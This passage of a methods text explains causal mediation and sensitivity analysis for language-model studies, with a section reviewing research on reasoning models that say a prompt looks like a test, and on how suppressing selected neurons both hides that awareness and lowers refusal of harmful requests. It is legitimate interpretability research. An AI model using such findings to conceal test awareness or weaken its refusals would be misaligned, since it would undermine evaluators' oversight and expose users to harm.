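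Fotouhi and colleagues reduced the dimensions because their formula requires positivity, which here means that any combination of activations and topic could have come from any of the prompts. This is nearly impossible when the prompt fixes the activations, because a full set of activations usually identifies the prompt. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail and the weights may then become extreme, and they capped the most extreme 5 per cent of values at each end. Compressing the data makes different prompts look alike but, unlike patching, does not produce runs in which one prompt occurs with another prompt's activations. They describe their experiments as preliminary and left it to future work to test whether disabling the MLPs they identified reduces toxicity.

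### When steering changes two things at once

Reasoning models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test. Steering them to write this less often also tends to make them refuse fewer harmful requests, which suggests that they refuse partly because they recognise the test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, point out that the steering vector may also act on refusal directly. A direction extracted from examples of one concept can overlap with the direction for another, so steering can change both behaviours even if neither affects the other.

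Their own steering test supports this suspicion. They steered QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, away from evaluation awareness on a set of harmful tasks called AgentHarm. The refusal rate fell from 31.0 to 23.1 per cent, while the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell only from 14.0 to 11.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Even if every lost mention had led to a lost refusal, this would account for only about 3 of the 7.9 points by which the refusal rate fell.

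To study the link more closely, Feng and colleagues ranked the model's roughly 1.8 million neurons by how much each one's activity differed between 147 sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. Only three of these sentences contained explicit refusal wording, so the ranking was not simply a search for refusals. They then held the top-ranked neurons at the average activity they had outside those sentences, both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote its reply. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers.

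Holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced the share of runs that mentioned a test from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent in every model and benchmark in the main experiments. In QwQ-32B it also reduced refusals. Refusals could have fallen because the text no longer mentioned a test, because the model's unexpressed awareness of being tested was weaker, or because the same neurons contribute directly to refusal.

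Feng and colleagues tested the role of the text using 1,208 pairs of runs in which the model never mentioned a test, whether or not the neurons were held. Holding 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent for random neurons. The loss of text about a test can't explain this fall, because these runs contained none. The pairs were selected partly by what the model wrote in the treated runs, but this excluded only 4 of 1,212 pairs, so it can hardly have produced the difference.

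To isolate the direct contribution to refusal, they computed a refusal direction from the difference in average activations between refused and accepted requests. With Δ for the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and r for the refusal direction, scaled to length one, they subtracted the part of the change along r:

Δ − (Δ·r)r

This version still suppressed mentions of a test but restored some of the refusals. They ran 440 requests from another benchmark, SorryBench, three times each with no intervention, with the neurons held, and with the neurons held but the refusal component preserved. The difference between the last two conditions gives the share for the refusal direction. They divided the rest according to whether the run without intervention had mentioned a test. The brackets contain 95 per cent intervals:

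| Neurons held | Change in refusal rate | Share from missing text | Share from unexpressed awareness and other internal changes | Share from the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −3.1 points | 10% [−9, 31] | 39% [−7, 87] | 51% [0, 97] |
| 10,000 | −5.7 points | 4% [−6, 12] | 39% [16, 62] | 57% [35, 83] |
| 20,000 | −9.3 points | 5% [−2, 11] | 47% [32, 63] | 48% [31, 64] |

The rarity of test mentions does not fully explain why the share for missing text is small. Mentions occurred in 108 of the 1,320 untreated runs, and the model refused in 93.5 per cent of these. If it had stopped refusing in all of them, the overall refusal rate would have fallen by 7.7 points, but the share in the last row is only about half a point. The text therefore seems to matter little on these requests. The model might refuse many of them anyway, so the text could matter more in borderline cases.

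The other two shares are less certain. The middle column, which Feng and colleagues treat as an upper limit on the role of unexpressed awareness, may be too low because they used the same untreated runs to sort the data and to supply the baseline. If runs that mention a test also refuse more often by chance, the comparison overstates the fall in those runs and understates it in the others. The last column measures the refusal component when the neurons' other contributions have changed. Changing only the refusal component in an otherwise normal run could give a different figure, just as the pure and total indirect effects can differ.

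The shares also depend on the choice of refusal direction. Using a single direction for all layers gave 35 and 55 per cent instead of 57 and 48. Feng and colleagues add that such directions do not capture everything that controls refusal, and they calculated the shares for only one model.

They also could not measure unexpressed awareness cleanly. Their probe for it distinguished test prompts from real ones fairly well, correctly ranking a random pair of one test prompt and one real prompt 81 per cent of the time. But when they held 30,000 random neurons fixed, the probe's score on the prompts fell 54 per cent as much as when they held the selected neurons fixed. The probe evidently responds to general disturbance as well as evaluation awareness.

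### Confounders that the treatment changes

In the refusal study, suppose we take the mention of a test as the mediator. Activity related to refusal may affect both whether the model mentions a test and whether it refuses, and the intervention changes that activity. This makes it a *treatment-induced confounder*, a common cause of mediator and outcome that the treatment itself affects. With L for the confounder:

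treatment → L → mediator → outcome

L → outcome

A simple linear system shows why the usual adjustments fail. Let

L = A + u

M = L + e

Y = L + M

where u and e are independent and each have a variance of 1. The treatment raises L and M by 1 and Y by 2. One unit of the change in Y comes through M and the other directly from L, so the indirect and direct effects are both 1.

| Analysis | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
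|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 1 |
| Leave L out | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Include L in both regressions | 0 | 0 |

Leaving L out raises the slope of M to 1.5, because the slope then includes part of L's own effect on Y. Including L in both regressions removes the treatment's entire effect, since all of it passes through L.

In this system, the analyst can still get the correct value of 1 by estimating the treatment's effect on M without L, estimating the slope of M with L included, and multiplying the two. But this relies on the equations being linear and having no interactions. In general, Y(1, M(0)) cannot be identified from the data because L is a recanting witness, meaning it would have to take its treated value on one route and its untreated value on the other. The residual stream in front of an attention head is another example. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized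 Interventional Indirect Effects*, notes that even a well-controlled randomised experiment cannot rule out a confounder like L.

Many researchers therefore estimate *interventional effects* instead. These replace a case's own M(0) with G(0), a value drawn at random from the untreated mediators of cases with the same pre-treatment covariates. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* gives the formula. Within each group of cases with the same covariates,

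average of Y(1, G(0)) = Σ E(Y | A = 1, L = l, M = m) × P(L = l | A = 1) × P(M = m | A = 0)

where the sum runs over all values l and m. The formula combines the treated distribution of L with the untreated distribution of M, as if the two were unrelated. To estimate it, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* recommends fitting one model for each of the three terms, simulating at least 1,000 values of L and M for every case, and averaging the predicted outcomes. The interventional indirect effect is the average of Y(1, G(1)) minus the average of Y(1, G(0)). The method still assumes that L and the covariates include every common cause of mediator and outcome, so it does not help with hidden ones.

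*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that interventional effects describe what happens to a group whose members receive randomly drawn mediators, so these effects have no meaning for an individual case. Miles shows that they can be nonzero even when no individual has an indirect effect.

Suppose that on half of the prompts a hint makes the model's reasoning lean towards B, but the model ignores its reasoning when it answers. On the other half, the model answers B whenever its reasoning leans towards B, but the hint never changes the reasoning. The hint has no indirect effect on any prompt. An analyst then pools all the hinted reasoning, half of which leans towards B, and reassigns it to the prompts at random. On the prompts where the answer follows the reasoning, half of the answers become B. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage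 points, although adding the hint changes no answers.

Miles considers assumptions that would rule out such results and finds that most of them also make the natural indirect effect identifiable. This leaves little reason to prefer the interventional indirect effect as a measure of mediation. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) applies a similar test to separable effects, which rely on splitting the treatment into parts, and finds that they can also fail it.

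With a language model, the analyst can draw the replacement reasoning from other runs of the same prompt, which removes the false effect in the example. If the mediator is the complete text and nothing else carries over, this is the transplant procedure, and the interventional and natural effects are equal. The two effects can differ if the mediator is only one feature of the text, because the treatment may change other features that affect both the mediator and the answer.

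### Comparing the remedies

In the false-mediation example, adding an exact measure of the difficulty U to the regression correctly reduces the slope of M to zero. But real difficulty ratings contain errors. If the rating is U plus independent noise with a variance of 1, its correlation with true difficulty is 0.71. Adjusting for this rating reduces the slope of M only from 0.5 to 0.33 and the false indirect effect from 0.25 to 0.17, so two thirds of the error remains. The rating should also come from before the treatment or from separate untreated runs, because otherwise it may be a treatment-induced confounder.

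In this example, comparing repeated runs of each question removes the error completely, without measuring difficulty. U is constant within a question, so only e makes the hesitation vary, and e has no effect on the answer. In practice, the rest of the reasoning can still confound such a comparison, as in the earlier example of careful and careless texts.

Setting the mediator removes every common cause, even those that the treatment changes. It is not enough, however, to show in one experiment that the treatment affects the mediator and in another that the mediator affects the outcome. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives a case in which both average effects are +0.2 but the indirect effect is −0.2. Ten prompts can produce these figures:

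| Prompts | Effect of treatment on mediator | Effect of mediator on outcome | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The mediator has a positive effect on the outcome for only six of the prompts, and the treatment does not change the mediator on any of those six. An analyst therefore has to measure both effects on the same prompts.

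The parallel design randomises the treatment alone in one group and both treatment and mediator in another. It does not meet this requirement, but it narrows the range of possible indirect effects. It can sometimes rule out an indirect effect of zero, which randomising the treatment alone never can. For example, if the treatment always switches the mediator on and the outcome always follows the mediator, the indirect effect has to be positive.

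Imai and colleagues assume no interaction between treatment and mediator to get an exact figure from a parallel design. The indirect effect is then the total effect from the first group minus the average controlled direct effect from the second. The assumption has to hold for every case, but the data can only show whether it holds on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the interaction averages zero and the method gives an indirect effect of 0, although the true value is 1.

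Their crossover design switches each person's treatment in the second round and holds the mediator at its first-round value. It needs no such assumption, but it does require that nothing carries over from the first round. To check this, researchers can leave the mediator free for a random subgroup in the second round and compare the results with those of people who had the same treatment in the first. With a language model, the first round does carry over if both rounds are in one conversation, because the second prompt includes the first answer.

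Both designs also assume that imposing a value on the mediator has the same effect as the value arising naturally. Imai and colleagues discuss magnetic stimulation of a brain region, where participants should not be able to tell whether they are receiving it. In language models, the assumption could fail if the imposed activations are outside the normal range or the imposed reasoning doesn't fit its prompt.

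Imai and colleagues propose *encouragement designs* for cases where researchers can influence the mediator but not fix it. The researchers nudge randomly chosen participants towards a particular value of the mediator. These designs give information about only part of the population, and they require the nudge to affect the outcome only through the mediator. An analyst studying a closed model might nudge it with an instruction to reason briefly and treat the length of its reasoning as the mediator. But the instruction is still in the prompt when the model writes its answer, so it may affect the answer directly.

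## Sensitivity analysis for a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome

Sometimes the analyst can neither set the mediator nor measure everything that might affect both it and the outcome. A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how the estimated indirect effect would change under a hidden confounder of a stated strength. Readers can then judge whether a confounder strong enough to matter is plausible, although the analysis cannot show whether one exists.

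Suppose a model answers B in 60 per cent of hinted runs. The hint makes the model's reasoning more hesitant, and the analyst has scored the hesitation (M) without setting it. From ordinary runs, the analyst estimates that the model would answer B 40 per cent of the time if it had the hint but its unhinted level of hesitation. The estimated total indirect effect is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

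A hidden confounder can bias only the 0.40. The 0.60 is a simple count, and the total effect is unbiased because the analyst assigned the hint at random. If a confounder has made the 0.40 too low, the estimated indirect effect is too large and the estimated direct effect is too small by the same amount. The methods below describe the confounder differently, but all estimate how wrong the 0.40 could be.

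### When to run one

An analyst needs a sensitivity analysis whenever the mediator comes from ordinary runs, whether it is a probe's score, the length of the reasoning or a grader's label such as "mentions a test". The analyst still needs one after randomising the treatment or adjusting for an imperfect difficulty rating.

Sensitivity analysis is not useful when the analyst has set the mediator exactly by patching, because patching has already removed hidden common causes. The analyst could still put a patching result into the formulas below and get an impressive number, but that number would not resolve the remaining doubts, such as whether the activation carries other information or the patch puts the model in an abnormal state. The same applies when the analyst moves a complete reasoning text to another prompt.

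### The correlation method

Imai and colleagues describe hidden confounding with a single number. With numbered errors, the two regression equations are

M = c₁ + bA + e₂

Y = c₂ + dA + gM + e₃

Here e₂ stands for everything else that affects the mediator and e₃ for everything else that affects the outcome. A hidden confounder contributes to both error terms, which makes them correlated. The sensitivity parameter ρ (rho) is that correlation, and sequential ignorability implies that it is zero.

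Fitting the second equation does not reveal ρ. Least squares always chooses slopes that leave the residuals uncorrelated with the mediator, even if the true errors are correlated with it. The method therefore leaves M out of the outcome regression and uses four quantities that the analyst can estimate:

- b, the slope from regressing M on A
- s₂, the standard deviation of the residuals from that regression
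- s₁, the standard deviation of the residuals from regressing Y on A alone
- r, the correlation between these two sets of residuals

For any assumed value of ρ,

indirect effect = (b s₁ / s₂) × [r − ρ √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the residual from regressing Y on A is ge₂ + e₃. Its covariance with e₂ is r s₁s₂, which equals gs₂² + ρs₂s₃, where s₃ is the standard deviation of e₃. So g = (r s₁ − ρs₃)/s₂. Adding ge₂ to e₃ does not change the part that e₂ cannot predict, so s₁²(1 − r²) = s₃²(1 − ρ²). Solving this for s₃, substituting it into the expression for g and multiplying by b gives the formula.

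Suppose the outcome is a continuous score, with b = 0.5, s₁ = s₂ = 1 and r = 0.4:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.14 |

The effect is zero exactly when ρ equals r, so r is the correlation needed to explain the result away.

The formula gives the right answer for the false mediation in the previous section, where difficulty affected both hesitation and error. If the noise in the outcome also has a variance of 1, then s₁ and s₂ are both √2 and r is 0.5. Setting ρ to zero gives the false indirect effect of 0.25. The true correlation between the error terms is 0.5, and setting ρ to that value gives the correct effect of zero.

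The analyst has no way to learn from the data that 0.5 is the right value. Suppose a different system has no hidden confounder and follows

M = 0.5A + e₂

Y = 0.5M − 0.25A + e₃

with independent errors of variance 2 and 1.5. If all the errors are normally distributed, this system produces data with exactly the same distribution, but its indirect effect really is 0.25. Imai and colleagues prove the general result. In their linear model, without the second half of sequential ignorability, every ρ between −1 and 1 fits the data equally well, and the indirect effect could be any number at all.

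A correlation between errors is hard to picture, so they also express ρ in terms of variance. For a single hidden confounder,

ρ² = (share of the variance of e₂ it explains) × (share of the variance of e₃ it explains)

For ρ to reach 0.4, the product of the two shares must therefore be 0.16. The confounder could explain 40 per cent of each, or 20 per cent of one and 80 per cent of the other. If it explains less than 16 per cent of either, it cannot bring the effect to zero, however much of the other it explains.

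In the newscast study, the estimated indirect effect of the public-order story on tolerance, through concern for order, was −0.51 (95 per cent interval −0.97 to −0.05). The estimate reaches zero at a ρ of −0.68, and the interval first includes zero at −0.49. Squaring −0.68 gives 0.46, so a confounder would have to explain at least 46 per cent of each error's variance to reduce the estimate to zero. Imai and colleagues give a smaller threshold, 27.7 per cent, which by the same formula would correspond to a ρ of about −0.53.

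The sign of ρ can matter more than its size. Imai and colleagues worried about confounding by political ideology, arguing that conservatism probably increases both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan. That would make ρ positive, and a positive ρ makes the indirect effect more negative. Such confounding could not have created the finding, however strong it was. An analyst should therefore work out the sign of ρ that a suspected confounder implies before considering how strong the confounder would have to be.

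The basic formula assumes linear equations, a randomised treatment, no interaction between treatment and mediator, and a confounder that the treatment does not change. If treatment and mediator do interact, the analyst can compute s₁, s₂ and r separately in each arm, using the treated runs for the total indirect effect and the untreated runs for the pure one. Each arm then has its own ρ. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (Kim, 2026) allows for an interaction and non-normal errors, and carries the uncertainty in the fitted regressions into the sensitivity curve.

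Many outcomes in language-model studies are binary, such as whether the model refuses. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* explains that the correlation method still works with a probit model if either the mediator or the outcome is binary. If both are binary, as when the mediator is whether the model mentions a test and the outcome is whether it refuses, the paper uses three parameters instead: the confounder's effect on the log-odds of the outcome, its association with the mediator in the untreated arm, and the change in that association under treatment.

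### A formula for a binary confounder

In 2010 VanderWeele published bias formulas for a binary confounder. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* explains that the bias is the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in its prevalence between the treated and untreated arms. For mediation, the analyst compares cases with the same mediator value.

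In the hint example, let the confounder be question difficulty. Hard questions make the reasoning more hesitant and the answer B more likely. Suppose that, at a given level of hesitation, 30 per cent of hinted runs and 70 per cent of unhinted runs involve hard questions. The shares differ because hesitation is a collider. Suppose also that hinted runs at that level end in B on 61 per cent of hard questions and 31 per cent of easy ones.

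The estimate of 0.40 is the average of these two rates when 30 per cent of questions are hard. But the analyst wanted the outcome at *unhinted* levels of hesitation, and 70 per cent of the questions that produce this much hesitation without a hint are hard. With that mixture, the average is 0.52. The bias formula gives the same correction:

0.3 × (0.30 − 0.70) = −0.12

corrected indirect effect = 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08

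The direct effect rises by 0.12, which leaves the total effect unchanged. With these two values fixed, the analyst can also subtract 0.12 from both ends of the confidence interval for the indirect effect, so an interval from 0.12 to 0.28 becomes one from 0 to 0.16.

The earlier example about doubt, in which the treatment had no effect on errors, provides an exact check. With doubt as the mediator, an analyst who did not know about difficulty would estimate an indirect effect of 0.076. Difficulty raises the error rate by 0.40. The share of hard questions is 0.19 lower in the treated arm, both among runs with doubt and among runs without it. The correction is 0.40 × −0.19 = −0.076, which brings the estimate to the true value of zero.

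This simple version assumes that both numbers are the same at every value of the mediator. If they vary, the analyst has to take a weighted average of their product over the mediator values. For the total indirect effect, each value is weighted by how often it occurs without the treatment.

Some researchers put a probability distribution on the unknown bias parameters instead of trying one pair of values at a time. The software package *BayesGmed* gives them a uniform distribution between −δ and δ, where the analyst chooses δ. This produces a single interval that reflects both sampling error and possible confounding, but readers can easily overlook how much of its width comes from the choice of δ. The distribution also treats positive and negative confounding as equally likely, which is a poor assumption for difficulty if the analyst has good reason to expect one direction.

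### Bounds and the mediational E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, derive a limit on the bias that requires no regression model and allows for any number of hidden confounders of any type. They work with ratios of probabilities, so the estimated indirect effect in the hint example is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and 1 means no effect. The analyst specifies two numbers:

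- the *outcome ratio*, which is the outcome's highest probability across values of the confounder divided by its lowest, among treated cases with the same mediator value
- the *imbalance ratio*, which is the largest factor by which any value of the confounder is more common in one arm than in the other, again at the same mediator value

These combine into a bounding factor:

bounding factor = (outcome ratio × imbalance ratio) / (outcome ratio + imbalance ratio − 1)

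Ding and VanderWeele prove that the true indirect effect is at most the estimate multiplied by this factor, where the imbalance ratio compares the treated arm to the untreated one. An analyst with a positive estimate usually wants to know how small the true effect could be. By the same argument, the true effect is at least the estimate divided by the factor if the imbalance ratio instead compares the untreated arm to the treated one.

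For the hard questions above, the outcome ratio is 0.61/0.31 = 1.97 and the imbalance ratio is 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. The bounding factor is 1.39, so the indirect effect is at least 1.5/1.39 = 1.08. The bias formula gave 0.60/0.52 = 1.15 for the same confounder. The bound is lower because it covers every confounder with these two ratios, including those that would bias the estimate more.

The *mediational E-value* reduces this to one number, the value that both ratios would need to have, if they were equal, to explain the effect away. Setting both to x gives x²/(2x − 1) = RR, where RR is the estimated ratio, and the solution is

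E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 1.5, this is 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. The two ratios need not be equal. A confounder with ratios of 2 and 3 would also be just strong enough. But both must exceed 1.5, because the bounding factor is never larger than either. If the estimated ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first.

Ding and VanderWeele illustrate the calculation with a study of genetic variants, smoking and lung cancer. The estimated ratio for the variants' direct effect, which does not pass through smoking, was 1.72 (95 per cent interval 1.34 to 2.21). The E-value is 2.83 for the estimate and 2.02 for the lower end of the interval. The ratio for the indirect effect through smoking was 1.03, and its interval included 1, so there was no clear effect for a confounder to explain away.

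The imbalance ratio is the harder of the two to judge, because it describes an association that appears only among cases with the same mediator value. Ding and VanderWeele cite earlier work showing that, in most settings but not all, it is smaller than both the treatment–mediator ratio and the confounder–mediator ratio. The smaller of those two can therefore serve as a rough upper limit. If the treatment does not affect the mediator, there is no imbalance.

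E-values also depend on how the analyst codes the outcome. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of requests with its own reasoning and 70 per cent with the original reasoning. The ratio for refusing is 1.29, with an E-value of 1.89. The ratio for complying is 0.10/0.30, which inverts to 3, with an E-value of 5.45. The same 20-point difference therefore looks fragile when the outcome is refusal and robust when it is compliance. Both E-values are correct, because the ratio relating the confounder to the outcome also changes with the coding, but E-values for different outcomes are not comparable.

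The method is general only in the form of confounding it allows. It still assumes that the treatment is independent of the hidden confounder and does not affect it, and that the hidden and measured variables together include every common cause.

### How strong is a plausible confounder?

A threshold such as ρ = 0.4 or an E-value of 2.37 is hard to interpret without a known confounder to compare it with. If difficulty ratings are available, for example, an analyst can add difficulty to both regressions and calculate what share of each regression's error variance it would explain if it were left out.

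For the mediator, this is the proportional fall in residual variance when difficulty enters the regression. For the outcome, the analyst takes difficulty's slope from a regression that also includes the treatment and mediator, squares it, and multiplies it by the variance of difficulty within an arm. Dividing the result by itself plus the remaining residual variance gives the share. (The simple fall in residual variance would be misleading here, because the mediator already picks up some of difficulty's influence when difficulty is missing.)

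Suppose the shares are 20 per cent for the mediator and 30 per cent for the outcome. Their product is 0.06, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.24. If the indirect effect after adjusting for difficulty is 0.20, as in the table, another confounder as strong as difficulty would reduce it to about 0.08. The effect would reach zero if the product of the shares were 0.16, nearly three times as large.

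The analyst can do the same for topic, treating all the topic categories together as one variable. Prompt length and the average length of responses to the same question in separate untreated runs are also suitable benchmarks, but the length of the response itself is not, because the treatment may change it. These comparisons don't limit how strong an unmeasured confounder could be, so they help only if the analyst can argue that the measured variables are probably the most important common causes.

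Benchmarks also work for E-values. In the example about doubt, the estimated indirect effect on errors is a ratio of 1.34. Difficulty has an outcome ratio of 5, from error rates of 50 and 10 per cent, and an imbalance ratio of 2.14. Together these give a bounding factor of 1.74. Because this is larger than 1.34, a hidden variable like difficulty could produce the whole effect.

Ohnishi and Li calibrate a sensitivity analysis in another way, for outcomes on an ordinary additive scale. For a case with covariates x, they calculate the probability of a mediator value m without the treatment and with it, and call this pair of probabilities the *bridge score*. Within one treatment arm, among cases with the same bridge score, those with mediator value m have the same mix of measured covariates as the rest. The analyst can therefore let the confounding vary with the mediator without making a separate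 assumption for every combination of difficulty, topic and length.

At each mediator value, the confounding error in each arm is at most

s × √(v × (t − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of treated outcomes among cases with the same mediator value and bridge score. The analyst chooses v, the largest share of that variance the hidden confounder could account for, and t, the largest factor by which knowing the mediator value could raise the probability of any value of the confounder. The estimated crossed outcome contains one such error from each arm, so with the same settings in both arms it can be wrong by up to twice this amount.

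Ohnishi and Li apply the method to an experiment in which 265 people saw news about immigration. The treatment combined a negative tone with a focus on Latino immigrants, the mediator was negative emotion, and the outcome was perceived harm on a scale from 2 to 8. The estimated indirect effect was 0.59, and s averaged about 1.47. With v = 0.25 and t = 1.1, the largest error is about 2 × 1.47 × √0.025 = 0.46, so the indirect effect stays positive. With v = 0.5 and the same t, the largest error is about 0.66, so the effect could be zero. At t = 1.25, the range of possible indirect effects includes zero for every v they plotted.

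This is a demanding standard, because it allows the errors in both arms to take their worst values at once. It also leaves the choice of t to the analyst, since Ohnishi and Li tie v to the observed variance but compare neither number with measured covariates. An analyst could add that comparison. In the doubt example, half of all questions are hard, but hard questions make up 83 per cent of the untreated runs with voiced doubt. This gives difficulty a t of 1.67, far above the values at which the immigration result fails.

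Ohnishi and Li also recommend reporting the full range of possible effects before any summary that averages over a probability distribution for the confounding. The data do not update that distribution, so the average depends on what the analyst assumed.

### When the mediator exists in only one arm

All these methods require a mediator value in both arms. If the treatment is permission to reason before answering, the untreated runs contain no reasoning to score. Tierney and Volfovsky (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation through Text*, faced the same problem in a study of human conversations. The experiment they analysed recruited about 1,500 American Republicans and Democrats and invited a random group of them to discuss gun control or immigration with someone from the other party. The treatment reduced political polarisation by an estimated 0.156 standard deviations. Tierney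 and Volfovsky wanted to know how much of this reduction came through the politeness of the partner's messages, but the control group had received no messages.

Among the 819 people who completed a conversation, a one-standard-deviation increase in the partner's politeness was associated with a further 0.069 fall in polarisation. Tierney and Volfovsky assumed that the same slope would hold in the control group and filled in the missing politeness scores to preserve it. They then varied the treatment's effect on politeness, which was unknown. The indirect effect first became statistically significant when this effect reached 0.09 standard deviations, where politeness accounted for about 4 per cent of the total effect. At 0.23, the difference in politeness between the two topics, politeness accounted for about 10 per cent.

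This analysis fixes the mediator's effect on the outcome and varies the treatment's effect on the mediator, the reverse of the correlation method, so it does not account for a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome. Tierney and Volfovsky acknowledge that a participant's own traits could both draw polite replies and make that person easier to depolarise. The slope of 0.069 was also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.035. Even a statistically significant effect can account for very little of the total effect.

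Tierney and Volfovsky point out that giving the control group a non-political conversation would have supplied the missing scores but changed the research question. An analyst who adds filler reasoning to a model's untreated runs faces the same trade-off. Tierney and Volfovsky also used statistical models of word patterns to search the conversations for mediators, but found no useful ones. They recommend using prior knowledge to choose which text features to test.

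### Checking the estimate against the model

With an open model, the analyst can compare the regression estimate with one obtained by setting the mediator on the same prompts. Suppose the regression gives an indirect effect of 0.20 and the intervention gives 0.08. If both estimate the same quantity, confounding has added 0.12 to the regression estimate. Solving the correlation formula for ρ, with the values used in the table, gives about 0.25. This lets the analyst measure ρ, which researchers studying people have to assume. The measured value could also serve as a benchmark for a closed model on the same task, though the two models may not be alike.

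The comparison requires an intervention that changes exactly what the regression measured:

| Measured mediator | Intervention that matches it |
|---|---|
| A probe's score along one direction | Change the activation along that direction only |
| The full output of an attention head | Patch the whole output |
| The complete reasoning text | Transplant the text |
| A label such as "mentions the hint" | None, because many different texts fit the label |
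| The length of the reasoning | None, because changing the length also changes the words |

Patching a whole activation is therefore no check on a regression that used a probe's score.

The two estimates must also refer to the same indirect effect, with the same outcome scale and prompt weights, and the replacement values should come from real runs. Even then, the estimates can differ for reasons other than confounding. Slopes that vary between prompts can bias the regression, and if a patch puts the model in an abnormal state, the intervention may be less accurate than the regression.

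The analyst can judge whether the difference between the two estimates is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly resampling the prompts, recomputing both estimates each time and looking at the spread of the difference. This accounts for both estimates using the same prompts. Agreement between them is good evidence against serious confounding on those prompts, although separate errors could cancel out.

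### Problems that a sensitivity analysis misses

The analyst has to choose ρ or the other parameters. Without an intervention on the mediator, neither more data nor better confidence intervals can replace that judgement.

The standard versions also exclude confounders that the treatment changes. Bo and Hu (2026) state this assumption for *MediPFN*, a recent method for computing intervals for indirect effects. In the previous section's linear example of such a confounder, the correlation formula gives the correct indirect effect of 1 when ρ is 0.71, but only because that system is linear and has no interaction. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* extends the bias formulas to interventional effects, which allow for measured confounders of this kind. The analyst then has to accept that those effects have a different meaning.

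An indirect effect can look very robust to hidden confounding when the mediator is wrongly placed in the causal order. The closer the mediator is to restating the outcome, the closer r is to 1 or −1, and the stronger a confounder must be to explain away the indirect effect. The Phase 4 confidence measure that Kumaran and colleagues rejected as "post-decisional" had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention. If that were r, only a ρ of −0.91 would bring the indirect effect to zero. A threshold this far from zero is therefore a reason to recheck the order of the variables.

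Post-treatment selection can make the treatment depend on the hidden confounder. All these methods assume the two are independent, and if they aren't, even the estimated total effect may be wrong.

Errors in measuring the mediator need a separate analysis. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, notes that they can bias both the direct and indirect effects. For example, if the true slope of the outcome on the mediator is 0.40 and a fifth of the variance in a probe's score within each arm is random error, the estimated slope is 0.32. With b = 0.5, the estimated indirect effect then falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and the other 0.04 is wrongly counted as a direct effect. In the standardised example, r also falls from 0.40 to 0.36, which makes the result look more vulnerable to confounding than it is. If the grader has seen the answer,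 its errors are not random and the bias can go in either direction.

### A reporting checklist

The review recorded whether each study ran a sensitivity analysis, which assumption it tested, how it did so, and whether it considered measurement error and interaction. For a language model, a report should also let readers check the order of the variables, the selection of examples and any intervention on the mediator:

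1. Define the treatment, mediator and outcome. For each, give the generation step, position and layer where these apply, and explain how the treatment can reach the mediator and the mediator can reach the outcome.
2. State whether the indirect effect is pure, total or interventional, and on what scale. Report the interaction, or all four average outcomes if the mediator was set.
3. Say whether the mediator was set or only measured. If it was set, describe the source of the replacement values and the result of putting a run's own value back.
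4. List every filter, where its information came from and how many examples it left in each arm. Say whether the estimates use fresh runs.
5. For a measured mediator, give the error rate of the probe or grader and say whether it had access to the answer.
6. List the common causes included in the regressions and when they were measured. Name the most likely missing ones and the direction in which each would bias the estimate.
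7. Name the sensitivity method and its assumptions. Show the indirect effect over a range of confounding strengths chosen in advance, and give the strength at which the estimate reaches zero and the strength at which its interval first includes zero.
8. Compare those strengths with the measured strength of difficulty, topic or another known common cause.
9. If the model allows it, set the mediator on the same prompts and report both estimates, along with any reason why they might not refer to the same quantity.
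10. Say whether the treatment could have changed any of the suspected confounders.
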